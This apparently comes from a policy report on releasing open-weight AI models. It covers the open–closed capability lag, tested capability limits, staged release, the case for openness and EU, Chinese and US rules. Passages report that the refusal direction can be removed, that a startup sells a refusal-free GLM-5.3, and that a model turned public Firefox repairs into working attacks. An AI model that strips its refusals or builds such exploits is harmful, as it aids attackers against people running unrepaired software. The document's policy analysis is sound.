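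These figures do not form a trend, because they come from different tests and models. AISI did find that the gap narrowed on its own tests, from 6–10 months through most of 2025. Barry's estimate predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The gap also depends on when it is measured, since Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out and falls another day behind every day until a better open model appears. Raschka counts only public models, so the gap to the laboratories' internal models may be greater.

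The effect of a release depends on how much it shortens the lag between closed and open models. A model that only equals the best open one gives attackers little new, but one that cuts the lag from six months to three takes away three months in which defenders could have used the closed model to find and fix flaws. The framework therefore recommends the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that surpass the closed frontier, standard tests for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. None of the estimates covers biology, where three months is little time to prepare for a new danger.

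The lag between open and closed models also doesn't measure how dangerous the open ones are. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had GLM-5.3 study Firefox repairs that were public but had not yet reached users. From these, the model developed working attacks on six unrepaired releases for roughly $1,000 each. Many criminals could afford that, however much better the closed models may be by then.

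### Releasing only what passes

Once the weights are public, a developer cannot watch users, ban them or repair their copies, and training that resists tampering works only for a limited time. The developer can instead promise a tested capability limit, meaning that the model cannot do a particular dangerous thing even after determined experts have tried to make it. This promise does not depend on anyone behaving well. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data can help a model meet the limit.

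Following this reasoning, the framework's most permissive category, the green zone, allows full release only where the risk is broadly acceptable both for the model and for the uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions that others may make. The framework also recommends a lower capability threshold than for hosted models, because no later safeguard can make up for a mistake.

This position is strongest in biology, where the harm could be enormous and most users would lose little. It is harder to apply to computer security, where attackers and defenders need the same skills, and a strict limit could hurt the small organisations that most need help. The limit also depends on a test that may miss abilities that a later tool or training method brings out.

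### Staged and restricted release

A developer that cannot rule out serious misuse may still have options between publishing the weights and keeping the model closed. It can let vetted researchers examine the model, offer it over an API while watching for abuse, or limit downloads to approved users. Outside experts can check the developer's claims, and the developer can still halt the release if they find something alarming. The framework assigns these options to its yellow zone, which covers models whose risks are tolerable only with further measures. For models in the red zone, it recommends suspending the release.

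Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then broadened access and added an API, and it published the full weights once it had finished its evaluations and preparations. The advantage of a staged release is that if security teams get a model two months before everyone else, they can use it to find flaws and distribute repairs before attackers have the same tool.

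The month after the release, the startup in Palo Alto was selling access to a version without refusals, and Lee's attacks used the public weights. Staging delayed these uses but did not prevent them, so its value depends on how much defenders accomplish in the meantime. A restricted release that never ends in publication could protect for longer, but that protection would end if one recipient shared the file. Someone also has to decide who is approved, and a well-known company will find it easier to qualify than a volunteer who maintains widely used software.

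### Why many people want the weights public

Much of what researchers know about refusal comes from open models. Arditi and colleagues could not have found the refusal direction through an API, and others could not have shown how easily it can be removed. Public weights also let outsiders check a developer's safety claims with the tools attackers would use.

Open weights have the practical benefit of making users independent of suppliers. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warned of a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* but also acknowledged that users can keep their data private and build on a model that no provider can change or shut down. Customers of Fable 5 had lacked that protection in June, when a government order led Anthropic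 to suspend the model for nearly three weeks.

*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, adds competition and local control to the arguments for open weights. By its figures, the best open model in September scored within three points of the best closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price. It also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. Most restrictions would still allow both uses, since nobody proposes to ban a crop-disease model. The case for publishing the most capable models therefore has to rest more on research, price and independence.

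Defenders of openness argue that the predicted security disaster has not come. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls writing that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Claude Mythos had become public in April. GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level of capability, and more than a month after its release, little unusual harm was publicly apparent. Lambert expected open models to accelerate existing risks without creating a new kind of disaster. A successful attack also requires several steps besides finding a flaw. For example, to use one of Lee's browser attacks, a criminal has to get victims to visit a prepared website.

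Disclosures of critical vulnerabilities then surged in late October. Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, hurried change in how the industry maintains software. The surge does not settle the dispute, because closed models also find flaws, and defenders are often the first to find the flaws that are disclosed.

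The disagreement depends largely on whether defenders can adapt faster than public capabilities grow. In computer security they have a chance, since a repair can reach millions of machines in days, but nothing comparable exists for a new pathogen. If a few months pass without serious attacks after the release of a strong hacking model, that is therefore some evidence for openness in computer security but almost none for openness in biology.

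### What the law asks of open models

European law does not exempt the most capable open models. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the EU AI Act's Code of Practice requires developers of open models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and hacking. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals barely changes a model's generality or capabilities, so the modifier's duties would depend on how regulators judge the effect on systemic risk. Those duties would also be hard to enforce against an anonymous uploader.

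China's national cybersecurity standards committee calls for model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared safety rules, tell users about risks and specify prohibited uses. These are only recommendations, and when someone uploads a modified copy of a model, they often leave out the licence's restrictions on use.

The United States requires less. According to Mozilla, it debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The federal framework for testing new models before release is voluntary and exempts open-source models, and Gizmodo reported in September that no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards. The startup that sells GLM-5.3 without refusals could therefore operate openly. If Congress chose to regulate, the startup would be one of the easier parties to reach because, unlike an anonymous uploader, it has an address,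 customers and servers.
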